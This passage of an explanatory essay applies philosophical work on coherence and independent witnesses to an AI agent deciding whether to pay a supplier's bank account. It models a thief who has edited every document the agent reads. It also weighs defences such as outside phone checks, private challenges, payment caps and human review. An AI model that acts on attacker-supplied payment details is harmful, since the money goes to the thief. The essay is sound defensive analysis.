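Staffan Angere replied with simulations, arguing that coherence is still a useful but fallible guide because higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases for nearly all the established measures. Other critics, including Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, question what the proofs hold constant when they compare two sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more things constant could make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

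Huemer later rejected his own 1997 argument. In 2011 he proposed a different account of independence, which requires that, given the first report, the second is still more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Harrow's documents can meet this condition if the main worry is separate careless errors, but not if the choice is between an accurate source and a thorough thief. In that case, once the email gives 9915, the web page will give 9915 whether the source is accurate or a thief.

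Ted Poston argues that the proof against BonJour depends on the probabilistic framework, and that Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence avoids it. Thagard judges claims partly by how well they explain the evidence, and gives observations some credibility of their own. That may help in science, where competing theories often explain different things. But "Harrow uses 9915" and "a thief changed every document to 9915" both explain all four documents, so the buyer would need other information to choose between them.

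The conclusions in this debate differ in how much they depend on independent witnesses.

| Conclusion | Does it need independent witnesses? |
|---|---|
| If Harrow has only one account, two different numbers can't both be right | No |
| Agreement makes careless error less likely | The errors must be separate, even if one source makes them |
| Agreement among weak witnesses can establish a claim | Yes |
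| Agreement among individually worthless witnesses adds nothing | Yes, in the standard proof |
| Greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth | No, because it fails even with independent witnesses |

The first row shows why a conflict detector is useful even when all the documents come from one supplier, since contradictions between them are a good reason to stop a payment. Agreement between them is a much weaker reason to make one.

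### Two worlds with the same documents

The theorem that a gate may act only when exactly one payment fits the evidence gives the same result without any probabilities. Suppose the attacker may control one domain, so k = 1, and consider two possible worlds:

- Harrow's account is 9915, and nobody has stolen its login.
- Harrow's account is 6140, and a thief with the login has written 9915 in every document.

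The agent receives the same four documents in both worlds, so a rule that pays 9915 in the first also pays the thief in the second. Pandey and colleagues conclude that when a payment detail appears in only one source, no safe gate can act on it without a trusted anchor.

With one source and k = 1, their voting rule requires N − k = 0 votes, so every possible account number qualifies, including numbers nobody has mentioned. If the buyer sets k = 0, only 9915 qualifies and the agent pays it, but the buyer has then assumed that nobody stole the login. Requiring all sources to agree doesn't help either, because a single source always agrees with itself.

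A second source reveals a disagreement but may not settle it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in SABER, their trust system for connected vehicles. If an honest vehicle and a hacked one give conflicting reports, and both have similar trust and evidence, the system may be unable to tell which report is false. SABER ignores a vehicle's own reports when judging that vehicle, but this rule doesn't resolve the conflict.

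SABER depends on other informed observers, so an object that no honest vehicle can see is even harder to handle. The Harrow agent has the same problem, because no other source has given it an account number to compare with 9915.

### Remedies and how each can fail

A check helps to detect theft only if a genuine supplier is more likely to pass it than a thief. After a pass, the odds change as follows:

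new odds of theft = old odds × P(pass if theft) / P(pass if genuine)

The old odds are 1 to 45. The table does not account for carelessness, and its pass rates are invented, so a buyer would have to replace them with its own estimates.

| Check | Genuine Harrow passes | Thief with the login passes | Odds of theft after a pass | Expected loss on €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another page of Harrow's website | 100% | 100% | 1 to 45 | €870 |
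| Ask the bank whether 9915 is in Harrow's name | 99% | 50% | 1 to 89 | €444 |
| Telephone Harrow on a number from an outside source | 98% | 5% | 1 to 882 | €45 |

Pandey and colleagues use a name match at the bank and a list of approved accounts as the anchor, so the documents alone cannot determine which account is paid. But a new supplier has no entry on the list. If a clerk creates one by copying 9915 from the registration form, the thief's number becomes the anchor, and the gate will accept it for every later invoice. The buyer therefore has to create the anchor from evidence outside Harrow's systems. A person can then make the difficult decision carefully, once, at enrolment.

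A telephone call can supply that evidence if the number comes from a source the thief couldn't have changed. This rules out the number on the invoice, which the thief may have replaced too. A number from an official company register is better, unless the same login lets someone edit Harrow's entry there. The call also helps only if Harrow is an honest company whose login was stolen. If the company itself is a fraud, its owner will truthfully confirm that 9915 is its account. To detect that, the buyer needs its own records, such as its warehouse's record of whether the goods arrived.

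Another approach is to ask a question whose answer the source couldn't have prepared. Suppose the buyer's warehouse counted the cartons in a trial delivery and kept the count private. The buyer asks Harrow for the number before paying. If there are 20 equally plausible answers, a thief who guesses has a 5% chance of passing. The challenge fails if the thief can also use the stolen login to look up the answer in Harrow's dispatch records. It also fails if the buyer can't check the answer, because the reply is then only a fifth statement from the same source.

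A thief could also pass two challenges that sound stronger. The buyer could send Harrow a random number to sign. A valid signature would prove that someone holds Harrow's key now and isn't replaying an old signature, but a thief with the key could produce one. The buyer could instead send a few cents to 9915 and ask how much arrived. The right answer shows that whoever replied can see the account, but a thief who owns the account can see it too.

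Delay gives the real Harrow time to discover the theft. Suppose that each day there is a 10% chance that Harrow discovers it and warns the buyer. After ten days without a warning, the odds of theft fall from 1:45 to about 1:129, because a theft would stay hidden that long only 35% of the time. The absence of a warning is evidence only if a warning would have reached the buyer. A thief who controls Harrow's mailbox could delete the warning, and a wholly fraudulent company has no honest staff to send one. The real Harrow might also notice nothing until the invoice is overdue, and by then an honest supplier would have reason to complain about the delay.

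The buyer can limit the damage instead of trying to establish the truth. With a 2.2% chance of theft, a €10 check costs more than the expected loss on any payment below about €460, so paying such invoices without a check can be reasonable. But a limit on each payment isn't enough, because a thief could collect €40,000 through 100 invoices of €400. The limit should apply to the total sent to an unconfirmed account. Small payments shouldn't raise it automatically, because a thief will accept several while waiting for a large one. They become evidence only when the real Harrow confirms through another route that the money arrived.

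If none of these remedies is available, the agent can abstain. It then won't pay the thief, but an honest supplier would also go unpaid. The agent could have to abstain often, since many facts in real records have only one independent source. Passing the decision to a person helps only if that person can obtain new evidence. A manager who rereads the same four documents and clicks "approve" can't tell the two worlds apart any better than the agent can. The agent should therefore tell the reviewer that all the support for 9915 comes from Harrow's own systems, and approval should require a record of the outside check that confirmed it.
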